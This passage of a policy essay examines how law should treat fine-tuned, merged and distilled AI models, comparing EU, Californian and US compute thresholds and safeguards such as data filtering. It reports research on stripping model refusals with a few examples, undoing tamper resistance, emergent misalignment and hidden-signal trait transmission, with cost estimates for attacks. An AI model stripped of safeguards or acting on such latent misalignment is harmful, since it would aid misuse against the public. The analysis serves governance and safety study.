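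Most of these experiments used training data containing only bad examples. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an objection that this is unrealistic and that researchers should mix in harmless data. The experiments in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) did so. Researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes, of which 10 to 30% were for fish dishes containing something poisonous and the rest were normal recipes for other food. The models gave no misaligned answers to standard questions, but the misaligned answers returned when the questions contained cues related to the harmful recipes.

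Checking the training data wouldn't reliably catch the problem either. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model produce lists of numbers, and removed any with sinister associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining numbers could still make it misaligned.

Emergent misalignment is a real hazard and a good reason to give modifiers guidance and better tests. But it only weakly supports requiring every modifier to get a licence, because many modified models show little sign of it, and an official reviewing an application would have trouble telling which ones did.

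### Closed models share some of the weakness

Opponents of restrictions on open-weight models point out that companies also sell fine-tuning of closed ones. Betley and colleagues produced their most striking results with OpenAI's closed models. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) cites research that used fine-tuning to compromise the safety training of both an open-weight Llama model and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. He argues that restricting the release of weights leaves this vulnerability in place. The US Commerce Department's NTIA also acknowledged in 2024 that people may be able to get around the safeguards on closed models, although it considered direct access to weights a way to remove those safeguards.

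The argument is right about the technology, and it means that rules on fine-tuning shouldn't exempt commercial services. It is less convincing as a case against treating open weights differently. A company that sells fine-tuning can withdraw a customer's modified model, but someone who downloads the weights can publish a modified version, which others can then use without knowing how to fine-tune.

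### Evidence of actual harm

In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. They warned against treating this as evidence of safety, because capabilities were rising quickly and governments might recognise a dangerous model only after its release.

Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This is the clearest case of serious harm from modification. The models involved would fall far below most definitions of a frontier model, so a licensing regime aimed at the largest language models would not address it.

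For language models, the evidence from 2026 is growing but still anecdotal. In May, NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported that several users of the social network X said they had made pornography with altered models. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. A user of a cybercrime forum recommended a tool for altering models to someone who wanted to make scam calls. These are mostly people's own claims, and none shows that an altered model made an attack possible. NPR also described legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and simulations of terrorist attacks for the police.

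Better evidence is hard to get, partly because original developers can't monitor copies on other people's machines. Investigators would usually learn of an altered model's role only if they seized the computer or the user boasted about it. The few known cases are consistent with either very little misuse or a fair amount.

### Risk compared with what is already available

Much of the disagreement is about what a released model should be compared with. Supporters of open release argue that officials should look at marginal risk, which is the additional harm a model makes possible beyond what people could do with existing models, search engines and textbooks. If a released model gives harmful advice about explosives that anyone can find in a library, its marginal risk is close to zero. Wallace and colleagues applied this reasoning when they compared gpt-oss, after hostile fine-tuning, with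 other open-weight models that had not been given that training. On most of their biology tests, at least one of the other models already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. If anything, the difference in training made the marginal risk of gpt-oss look larger than it was.

Marginal risk is a sensible measure for a single decision. Blocking one model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is easy to get, and it loses the benefits of release, such as independent safety research and models for neglected languages. But the measure can mislead when officials apply it to one release after another. Suppose each new open-weight model scores 3 points more than the last on a 100-point test of dangerous ability. After ten releases, the best available model scores 30 points more, although no developer added more than 3. Officials would also need a fixed limit on dangerous ability, above which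 they would refuse a release even if it scored only slightly higher than the last.

The marginal-risk argument suggests that regulation of fine-tuning should focus on the original developer. The first person to publish a version of a powerful model without safeguards may add a great deal of risk, but the hundredth adds almost none, because anyone who wants such a version can already download it. If a rule treated both alike, regulators would direct most of their effort at people who made little difference, and would reach the first publisher only after the file was public.

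## When a modified model counts as a new model

Any law that attaches duties to a model needs a rule for altered copies. If every altered copy counted as a new model, a licensing authority would get an application for each version of a popular open-weight model, but if none did, a modifier could retrain a model almost completely under the original developer's approval. Most rules so far set a threshold based on how much computing power the modifier uses, and the thresholds are so high that hardly any modifiers reach them.

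### One fine-tuning job under several rules

Suppose the example model is open-weight and a company downloads it. The model has 200 billion active parameters and took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train on 100 trillion tokens. The company fine-tunes it on one billion tokens, roughly the text of 8,000 novels. By the usual formula, this takes:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^9) = 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP

The original training took 100,000 times as much compute as the modification, so the company has added 0.001%. An Nvidia H100 chip running at half its peak speed would need about 670 hours for the modification, which would cost about $1,350 at $2 an hour.

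The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, but it doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the result. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the test its officials will apply. A modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the danger of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the example model, a third is 4 × 10^25 FLOP, or further training on about 33 trillion tokens.

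Many developers don't publish their training compute. If a modifier doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk (10^25 FLOP). The line for the example model would then fall to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, twelve times lower. For a less advanced general-purpose model, the substitute is a third of 10^23 FLOP. The billion-token job is far below the line either way.

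The one-third test applies only to modifications by someone other than the original developer. When the original developer keeps training its own model, the Commission treats the result as the same model, however much computing power the developer adds. If a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API, which of them counts as the modifier may depend on who controls the weights.

The State of California's vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) used a fixed number instead of a fraction. Fine-tuning a covered model would have produced a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The modifier would then have had a developer's duties. The cost condition would rarely have mattered, because 3 × 10^25 operations take about 17 million hours on an H100 at half speed, which would cost more than $10 million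 unless the chip rented for less than 60 cents an hour. A state agency could have changed the compute figure from 2027.

thezvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* points out that under an earlier draft of SB 1047, a model would have stopped counting as a derivative once a modifier had used more than 25% of the original model's compute on it. For the example model, 25% is 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as the later fixed threshold. For larger models, the 25% threshold would have been higher than the fixed one. If the original had taken 10^27 FLOP, for example, it would have been 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

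The Commission defends its fraction by arguing that fine-tuning a larger model on the same text takes proportionally more computing, so a fixed threshold would treat people who modify large models more strictly for the same amount of new data. The fraction is therefore a fairer measure of how much training the modifier has done, but not of how much danger that training has added.

The US export rule of January 2025 combined both methods. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) explains, it required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for allied countries. The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted models developed from published weights, provided the additional training took no more than 10^25 operations or 10% of the original training,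 whichever was higher. For the example model, the limit would be 10% of the original training, or 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

A company that crossed this line by adding 2 × 10^25 operations would have needed a licence to send the resulting model to many countries if it kept the weights private, but not if it published them for everyone to download. The Commerce Department began rescinding the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with its licensing requirements, and told officials not to enforce it.

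Dean Ball's draft federal statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), sets no threshold for modification. It defines anyone who "fine-tunes or otherwise substantially modifies" a model's weights as the developer of the resulting model. The company with the $1,350 job would be a developer, and so would a student who fine-tuned the model over a weekend.

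Under Ball's proposal, most modifiers would count as developers but have no duties. Only developers that have spent at least $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 36 months would have to publish a safety framework. Developers with at least 25 million monthly users would have to publish a description of how their models should behave if minors might foreseeably use them. S. 5616, a 2024 Senate bill, defined developers almost as broadly but would have required each of them to test their version and notify officials before deployment.

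The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that would cap post-training, meaning any training after the initial pass over text. Unlike the other rules, the treaty would forbid modifiers from exceeding its limit. A modifier who crosses the EU's line may continue but takes on a provider's duties. Such a cap can slow the growth of capabilities, but a modifier could still remove a model's refusals while staying well under any cap that allowed ordinary fine-tuning.

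| Rule | Line for the example model | Further training needed to reach it | Multiple of the billion-token job |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | 33 trillion tokens | 33,000 |
| SB 1047 | 3 × 10^25 FLOP and $10 million | 25 trillion tokens | 25,000 |
| US export rule | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 10 trillion tokens | 10,000 |
| Ball's draft | None | Any fine-tuning | Not applicable |

### Whom the compute tests exempt

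The compute tests exempt nearly everyone who modifies a model. Even a well-funded modifier who used 1% of the original compute (1.2 × 10^24 FLOP) to make the example model more capable would reach only a tenth of the lowest threshold in the table. According to the survey by Davidson and colleagues, fine-tuning on that scale can improve a model at a particular task as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would.

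Removing safeguards takes far less compute. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers compromised a closed OpenAI model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. If each example were 500 tokens long, one pass over all ten would take 6 × 10^15 FLOP on the example model, and the EU's threshold is almost seven billion times higher. Some developers have tried to train models to resist such tampering, but UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that modifiers can undo current methods within minutes, using a few dozen examples.

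Gomes concludes that the modifications that matter most are invisible to regulators. This is true of the compute tests, but lowering the threshold would not fix them, because compute measures how much someone trained a model, not what they trained it to do. A threshold low enough to cover someone who removed a model's refusals with ten examples would also cover everyone who taught a model to write recipes with ten or more. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025.

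Regulators intended their rules to exempt almost everyone. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", so that most developers can build on existing models without an excessive burden. In its guidelines, the Commission acknowledged that few modifications currently reach a third of the original compute, and described the test as mainly forward-looking. It also wanted conditions that are simple to check, because many people have to work out whether the law applies to them. In the export rule, US officials judged that the benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence currently outweighed the risks.

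The Commission gives another reason that is easier to defend on safety grounds. It thinks the original developer can't reasonably foresee how a modification using more than a third of the original compute will change the model's systemic risk, so the modifier has to assess that risk. This implies that the original developer can foresee the effects of smaller modifications, which is usually true for the removal of safeguards. The developer can expect people to strip the refusals from a popular open-weight model, and can do the same itself before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If the law makes the original developer plan for that, exempting the thousands of people who later do it loses fairly little safety.

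The argument works less well when the modifier has something the original developer lacks. Suppose a research institute fine-tunes the example model on a billion tokens of unpublished virology records. The original developer couldn't have tested for the result, because it has never seen the records. The institute might create a dangerous model with 0.001% of the original compute, and under the one-third test the institute would look like any other small modifier.

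In principle, officials could still treat the institute as a provider, because the Commission presents the one-third figure as indicative. The underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly. A small modification that greatly increased systemic risk would count as significant, while 34% more training on ordinary text could cross the threshold and change little. But the Commission's FAQ describes the figure as the whole test, so a modifier below the threshold who read only the FAQ would feel safe. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, so a modifier who relied on the FAQ could now be fined.

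Renaming a modified model creates more uncertainty. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) suggests that a modifier who stays below the one-third threshold may still become the provider by putting the model on the market under its own name or trademark. Orrick bases this on the EU's general guide to product rules, which the Commission cites. Almost everyone who publishes a modified model gives it a new name, as the Stanford team did with Alpaca. If a new name were enough, a large share of commercial modifiers would become providers and the one-third threshold would hardly matter. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's term "exceptional circumstances".

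Modifiers may reach the thresholds more often as methods change. The later stages of training were estimated to take 10 to 20% of total compute in mid-2025. Repeating them on the example model would take between 1.2 × 10^25 and 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to pass the export rule's threshold in most cases but neither of the other two. The Commission planned to review its compute thresholds in 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

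### SB 1047's treatment of small modifications

SB 1047 went further than the EU guidelines in dealing with modifications below its threshold for a new model. The bill would have required the original developer to take reasonable care that "covered model derivatives" didn't pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. These derivatives included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies altered by a method other than fine-tuning.

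On a literal reading of California's text, a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations was a derivative only if the fine-tuning also cost more than $10 million. The $1,350 job would then have produced neither a covered model nor a derivative. This was probably a drafting mistake, since it would have excluded nearly all the fine-tuned copies that the category seems to be for.

Other parts of the bill would have reduced this problem. Before training began, the original developer would have had to describe how its tests would assess the risks of "post-training modifications", which the bill defined to include fine-tuning of any size, access to new tools, and the removal of safeguards. The developer would therefore have had to consider the risk of someone fine-tuning its model on ten examples for 20 cents, even if the resulting model had no legal status of its own.

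### Drawing the line by purpose

A law can regulate a modified model according to its purpose, whatever the size of the modification. The EU now does this for "nudifiers", systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a recent amendment to the AI Act bans selling or releasing a system in the EU for the purpose of making such images or child sexual abuse material. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Williams and colleagues cite a British bill from 2025 with a similar offence covering AI models optimised for making child sexual abuse material.

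A purpose test suits this kind of harm because the modifier's intention is often easy to prove. If someone fine-tunes an image model on thousands of nude photographs and advertises the result as a nudifier, officials could establish the purpose from the training data, the advertising and the instructions for users. The modifier doesn't need to run any technical test, and officials don't need to know how much computing was involved.

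A modifier can evade a purpose test with a vague description, for example by publishing a model without refusals and saying it is for research. Mayer Brown describes how the Commission would prevent a similar evasion in its rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under draft guidance from May 2026, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, officials would treat those uses as part of its purpose. A rule for modified models could include the same presumption, but it would put more pressure on careful companies than on anonymous modifiers, who could forbid misuse in the description and expect nobody to obey.

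A test based on purpose also misses harmful changes that nobody intended. A clinic that fine-tunes a model on its own letters has an innocent purpose, even if the model becomes more willing to help with a crime. The institute with the virology records might also have an innocent purpose, such as developing vaccines.

Ball's draft has a purpose test for one kind of product, language models designed mainly for children. Developers of any size would have to publish a description of such a model's intended behaviour and its test results relevant to minors. Whoever fine-tunes a model counts as its developer, so a two-person company that turned an open-weight model into a children's reading tutor would have to publish both. The same company would have no duties under the draft if it turned the model into a hacking assistant for adults.

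### Drawing the line by changed capability

Williams and colleagues suggest that some modifiers might have to test their models for new dangerous capabilities. A modified model would then count as new if it could do something dangerous that the original couldn't, or do something dangerous appreciably better than the original. The one-third test is supposed to determine much the same thing.

The modifier would have to give the original and modified models the same tests of, say, hacking and biology, with the same tools and time to reason. Otherwise a better score might come from the software around the model instead of the fine-tuning. The modifier would also have to distinguish ability from willingness to answer. If the original refuses half the questions on a biology test and the modified version answers them all, the score will rise even if the model has learned no biology.

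Small differences are hard to distinguish from luck. Suppose the original gets 40% of 200 hacking questions right and the modified model gets 46%. If the questions were independent samples, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, would be:

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 200 + 0.46 × 0.54 / 200) ≈ 0.049

The standard error is about 5 percentage points, so a 6-point gain could easily be due to chance. The modifier would need about 540 questions for the gain to be twice the standard error. Giving both models the same questions and comparing their answers one by one would help, but few hobbyists would know how to do the analysis, and many of the best tests of dangerous biological knowledge are not public.

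A capability test would therefore suit large companies and specialist laboratories much better than the average modifier. A regulator could make the test easier for modifiers by having the original developer publish the results of its own worst-case fine-tuning. If those results showed that the example model could reach 55% on the hacking test, a modifier whose version scored 46% would know that it had stayed within what officials had already considered. The modifier would need to test only its own version. This approach would still miss dangers that nobody thought to test for in the original.

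### Drawing the line by lost safeguards

In line with the aviation rule on significant changes, a regulator could also treat a modified model as new if it has lost a safeguard that the original's approval depended on.

The modifier would give the model a fixed list of dangerous requests and count the refusals, then give it a list of harmless requests to check that it hadn't just become unhelpful. The test would take little computing. Producing a token takes about 4 × 10^11 FLOP on the example model, so 1,000 answers of 500 tokens would take 2 × 10^17 FLOP, about one six-thousandth of what the billion-token fine-tuning took. Another model could mark most of the answers. The clinic could run the test in an afternoon if someone gave it the questions and the software.

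A regulator would have to choose between a relative standard and an absolute one. Under a relative standard, a modified model would count as new if its refusal rate fell by more than, say, 5 percentage points. The comparison should be with the model that officials originally assessed. If modifiers could compare their version with the copy they started from, they could fine-tune an uncensored version and truthfully report that they had removed no safeguards. An absolute standard avoids this problem by setting a fixed minimum refusal rate, as China does with its 95% requirement for public AI services.

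A test that only checked refusals would miss several kinds of danger. The models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code usually still refused explicitly harmful requests, so a good test would also have to include ordinary questions and check the answers for deception and malice. Fine-tuning can also give a model new knowledge without affecting its refusals, as with the virology records, though the refusals would still offer some protection until somebody removed them.

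Some safeguards are not part of a model's weights. A company that offers a model through its website may screen questions with a separate program, and anyone who runs the downloaded weights does so without that program, even before modifying them. The test therefore works only for protections that came with the released file, and there would be nothing to measure if the original developer had released a model that never refused requests.

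People who remove safeguards deliberately don't need a test to know it, and many wouldn't report it. Testing is mainly useful for modifiers who remove them by accident, who are also the most likely to cooperate. The nudifier ban considers both a system's purpose and its safeguards. Mayer Brown notes that it also applies to systems put on the EU market without reasonable measures to prevent such images. A modifier who means no harm but removes the protections from an image generator and sells it could therefore break the law. To check those protections, the modifier would have to try to make the model produce the images, which can itself be a crime when they show children.

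For most modifiers, a test of lost safeguards seems the best of these options. It costs little to run, it detects the change that most often matters, and a modifier can run it without understanding how the original developer trained the model. Capability tests are worth the extra trouble for the few modifiers with unusual data or large budgets. A compute threshold could still help find some of those with large budgets, and purpose could be the basis for banning a few products outright.

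### Repeated modifications

Suppose three companies modify the example model in turn, each starting from the last one's version and adding 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Each addition is 20% of the original compute, below both the EU's threshold and SB 1047's. The three additions total 60%, and the final model may have little in common with the one officials assessed.

Orrick points out that the Commission's guidelines don't settle whether even one company's successive modifications count together. Because the Commission considers a model's whole life and cumulative compute, Orrick advises modifiers to keep a running total. The question is harder when separate companies modify a model in turn. If their contributions did count together, the second company would exceed the threshold at 40%, having contributed only half of that total, and it would need its predecessor's records to know. No one is required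 to share those records, and the previous modifier may be an anonymous account on a hosting site. UK AISI describes techniques for tracing which model another descends from, but people can get around them with some effort.

The EU's threshold also rises once a modifier crosses it. If a modifier adds 5 × 10^25 FLOP to the example model, the result counts as a new model with a cumulative total of 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. The next modifier could add up to a third of that total, about 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP, without becoming a provider, even though the same amount of training would have made the first modifier one.

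### Merged models

People also make new models by merging existing ones. The usual method is to average the weights of two or more models derived from the same original, to try to combine their abilities. This requires no training and only a few arithmetic operations per weight, so someone can merge two large models with very little computation.

Under the EU guidelines, when a model combines existing weights, the Commission counts the compute that went into training those weights. Two companies might each fine-tune the example model with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the 4 × 10^25 threshold. If a hobbyist then averaged the two versions, and the Commission counted both companies' compute as part of the hobbyist's modification, the total would be 5 × 10^25 and the hobbyist would become the provider of a model with systemic risk. As a provider, the hobbyist would have to document the data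 used in the modification without having seen any of it.

The guidelines don't work through a case like this, and officials might well decide it differently. SB 1047 was clearer. It defined fine-tuning as adjusting weights by exposing a model to additional data. Averaging two sets of weights uses no additional data, so the merged model would have been a derivative however much computing had gone into the original models. Under Ball's draft, the hobbyist would be a developer if the merger "substantially modifies" the weights, but would have no duties without a large budget, millions of users or a product for children.

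Testing a model's behaviour avoids this accounting. Someone who wants to publish a merged model can test it with the same dangerous questions used on any other model, without knowing who trained the original models or for how long. The last of several companies to modify a model can do the same.

### Distilled models

Distillation breaks the connection between the weights altogether, because the new model may not contain any of the old one's. Suppose a company has the example model write a trillion tokens of text, then uses the text to train a new model with 20 billion parameters from scratch:

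writing the text: 2 × (2 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^23 FLOP

training the new model: 6 × (2 × 10^10) × (1 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP

The Commission doesn't count the 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP that went into the example model. The new model's own training takes just over 10^23 FLOP, so it would normally count as a general-purpose model with the company as its provider. When assessing systemic risk, the Commission also counts the computing used to write the text, unless the text is publicly accessible. Including that computing brings the total to 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the 10^25 threshold. If the company had the example model write ten times as much text and kept only the best tenth, the discarded text would count too, but the total would be 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the threshold.

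The distilled model is therefore legally a new model, but it isn't presumed to pose systemic risk, even if it has learned some of the original's most dangerous skills. SB 1047 had a similar gap. A model trained from scratch isn't a copy, so it wouldn't have been a derivative, and it would have needed more than 10^26 operations of its own to be a covered model. The 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act did cover distilled models, but only if the computing had cost more than $5 million. If the chips ran as efficiently as in the fine-tuning example, the writing and training in this example would together cost about $585,000, so the act wouldn't have covered the distilled model either.

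Stanford's Alpaca was both a fine-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA and a distilled version of an OpenAI model. The EU's one-third test would compare the computing power the Stanford team used only with what Meta used to train LLaMA. It would not count OpenAI's model, even though Alpaca's new behaviour came from that model.

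## Duties on original developers and on those who modify their models

A test for when a modified model counts as new doesn't settle who has to keep that model safe. Williams and colleagues compare three approaches. A government could put duties on modifiers, make original developers limit the harm that modification can do, or pass no new rules and rely on liability law and official guidance.

### Duties on modifiers

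A modifier might have to register with an authority, update the original developer's documentation, test the new version, repair any safeguards it had weakened, and report accidents. The law could also ban some activities, such as fine-tuning on data about chemical or biological weapons. Williams and colleagues want the duties to be proportionate to the change. Suppose the original developer's safety case depends on the model refusing 98% of a set of dangerous requests. A clinic that fine-tuned the model on its own letters might only have to show that its version still refused 98%, instead of writing a new safety case.

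Regulators could then act against a dangerous version directly, and honest modifiers would know what the law expected of them.

The main objection to regulating modifiers is that there are so many of them. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify OpenAI's models, grew from more than 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. Small companies might leave the market because of the cost of complying, or ignore the law and hope that nobody checks. If thousands of modifiers needed safety cases, there would be too few experts to write or review them properly. This argument is convincing against regulating every modifier, but much weaker against regulating the few whose changes are clearly dangerous.

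### Duties on original developers

Williams and colleagues suggest that a law could require the original developer to:

- test how modification might make the model more dangerous, and act on the results
- monitor customers' fine-tuning, and cut off anyone who trains on weapons data or strips out safeguards
- block fine-tuning above a limit, such as 10% of the original training compute, or make extra checks
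- vet customers before letting them modify the model
- leave a safety margin for improvements that modifiers are likely to make
- state in its terms which modifications it prohibits
- tell modifiers what the model can and can't do

These duties would fall on a small number of well-funded companies, and several of those companies say they already do much of this.

Monitoring, blocking and vetting don't work for an open-weight model, so almost everything useful has to happen before publication. Even with a closed model, customers may disguise harmful fine-tuning as something innocent.

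A regulator with power only over original developers couldn't act against a modifier who published a dangerous version. A company might exploit this by setting up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the law forbids the parent to do. Strict duties could instead lead more cautious companies to forbid modification altogether, or to store customers' conversations for long periods to prove that they were monitoring use.

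### Liability and guidance

Tort law, which lets people sue for harm, requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure others. If a company fine-tuned a model to advise on medicines and barely tested it, a patient who took a dangerous dose on its advice could sue. The threat of a lawsuit discourages carelessness even about risks that no legislator thought to list, and it puts little burden on people whose modifications are harmless.

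But a court can only award damages after the harm. The patient would also have to prove both that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused the injury, which is difficult without access to the company's records. Liability is even weaker against catastrophes, because a hobbyist who helped cause a thousand deaths could never pay the damages.

Guidance does not require legislation, and it lets officials try out requirements before making them compulsory. Courts might also use it to decide what counts as reasonable care. But people can ignore it, and those who remove safeguards on purpose are among the most likely to do so.

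### When to regulate modifiers directly

Williams and colleagues propose starting with voluntary guidance for original developers and modifiers. Under their proposal, once a government regulates original developers, it should require these developers to consider modification in their risk assessments and take precautions where feasible. Meanwhile, officials would investigate whether harm involving AI came from modified models. If enough of it did despite the other measures, the case for regulating some modifiers would be stronger.

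This order keeps the law narrow, but the last step depends on evidence that may never be found, because it is so hard to prove that a modification caused a particular harm. For a risk such as a biological attack, the evidence might also come only after an attack.

They sketch a test for choosing which modifiers to regulate. A modifier would have duties only if the original model was already regulated and the modifier had either:

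- altered its safeguards significantly, on purpose or knowingly, or
- had some other reason to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk.

Such a reason could be a warning from the original developer, a large improvement on tasks in high-risk fields, or heavy use of computing. They suggest that the computing threshold for modifications might start at 10% of the threshold for regulating original models. If the original threshold were 10^26 FLOP, that would be 10^25 FLOP, or about 8 trillion tokens of further training on the example model.

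A modifier who met the test would have to register, then show either that the risk was still acceptable or that they had taken adequate measures, such as confining the model to a restricted environment. The law could exempt a modifier who removed safeguards if the original developer had shown that the model was harmless without them.

The test handles two of the hardest cases well. Someone who used ten examples to strip out a model's refusals would have duties, however little computing it took. An institute that fine-tuned a model on unpublished virology records probably would too, since it would have reason to suspect a danger. The clinic would have no duties as long as it didn't know that its model had become less safe, which gives it a reason not to find out. A law could reduce this problem by letting a modifier who discovered the damage before release repair it without registering.

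Williams and colleagues combine several criteria because they found drawbacks in every one they considered. An appendix to their paper compares them, including these:

| Criterion | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the modifier's business | Easy to measure | Poor guide to risk |
| Amount of fine-tuning data | Easy to measure | Misses small but harmful datasets; modifiers can stop just below the limit |
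| Type of fine-tuning data | Targets training that is more likely to be dangerous | Hard to separate weapons-related biology from general biology |
| Improvement in capability | Good guide to some risks | Nobody can measure it until after the modification |
| Control over the weights | Targets people better able to reduce the risk | Misses fine-tuning through an API |

Even this narrower test would cover a lot of people. According to Casper and colleagues, modifiers have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Not all of the original models would be powerful enough to regulate, but officials would still have trouble finding the people responsible, so the original developer's precautions matter a great deal.

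### Filtering the training data

A developer can try to stop a model from learning dangerous information. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the data and removed text related to biological threats from the others' training data.

Their filter first searched each document for terms from a list of suspicious terms. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two and were kept. The strictest version deleted all the rest, about 8% of the main training set. In a milder version, a small AI classifier checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept those that looked harmless. This two-step filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

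The researchers tested what the models had learned with public questions about biology that is related to weapons but relatively harmless in itself. Some questions were too easy to guess, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-option test. After the researchers removed questions like these, the filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer separately. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

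They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this for 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, so a modifier would be unlikely to bring it back by accident.

This is the best result so far for a safeguard in an open-weight model, but computing costs alone wouldn't deter a determined attacker. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips. Training the much larger example model on the same amount of text would take:

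6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3.05 × 10^8) ≈ 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP

This would cost about $410, at $2 an hour for an H100 chip running at half speed. O'Brien and colleagues think that getting good data would be harder than getting computing power. The datasets and tests they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous data might be harder to obtain. The need for such data would stop most hobbyists but not a government, and the virology institute would already have it.

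The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a web search tool. A person who can find that information can also read it without the model, so this is a smaller concern than whether the result applies to frontier models. The models in the experiment were small, had no training in following instructions, and answered only multiple-choice questions.

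Results for gpt-oss were less encouraging. OpenAI filtered the model's training data for hazardous biology and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved, and found no clear difference in biological ability. Halving a dataset may leave enough for the model to learn from.

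Casper and colleagues conclude from these and other studies that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It works poorly against general habits, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which a model can pick up from almost any text. They consider it an open question whether filtering can limit hacking, because attacking a computer system takes many of the same skills as defending it.

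### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also try to suppress dangerous knowledge after a model has learned it. One method, circuit breaking, trains the model so that dangerous text disrupts its internal calculations but harmless text does not. A variant also simulates attacks on those calculations during training so that the model learns to resist them.

O'Brien and colleagues tested both versions of circuit breaking because earlier research had found it the most resistant method available. Before any fine-tuning, it hid biological knowledge about as well as filtering did. Fine-tuning undid it far sooner than it undid filtering, and even fine-tuning on the harmless Wikipedia text quickly made it ineffective. They didn't test another method, TAR, because previous studies had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent.

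Circuit breaking was more useful when combined with filtering. It stopped the models from using dangerous information supplied in a prompt, which filtering can't do. But no combination withstood attackers who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

A year later, Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Developers can therefore only hope to make tampering require a lot of data and training. A safeguard that can be undone in a few hundred training steps is not a serious obstacle.

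### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese AI company Moonshot tried filtering on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing material related to cyberattacks from its training before publishing the weights. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report, the company cut this material from both the training text and the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trial and error. Moonshot said it didn't want its open weights to extend the absolute limit of what AI could do in hacking.

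Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, the new model would have scored 57.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor, K3. The cuts removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth of the improvement. The released model was still more than twice as good as K3 at exploiting software flaws.

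The release was defensible by Moonshot's own standard, since DeepSeek's model scored higher. But this is a marginal-risk argument, and it has the usual weakness that a series of such releases can raise the overall level of risk.

The cuts may also have come too late to remove much. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model is K3 with a lot of additional training. It presumably kept what K3 had learned about hacking, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data before training began. The scores compare two versions that Moonshot trained itself, so they don't show how far a modifier could raise the 81%. Someone who restored the missing practice tasks might recover much of the difference.

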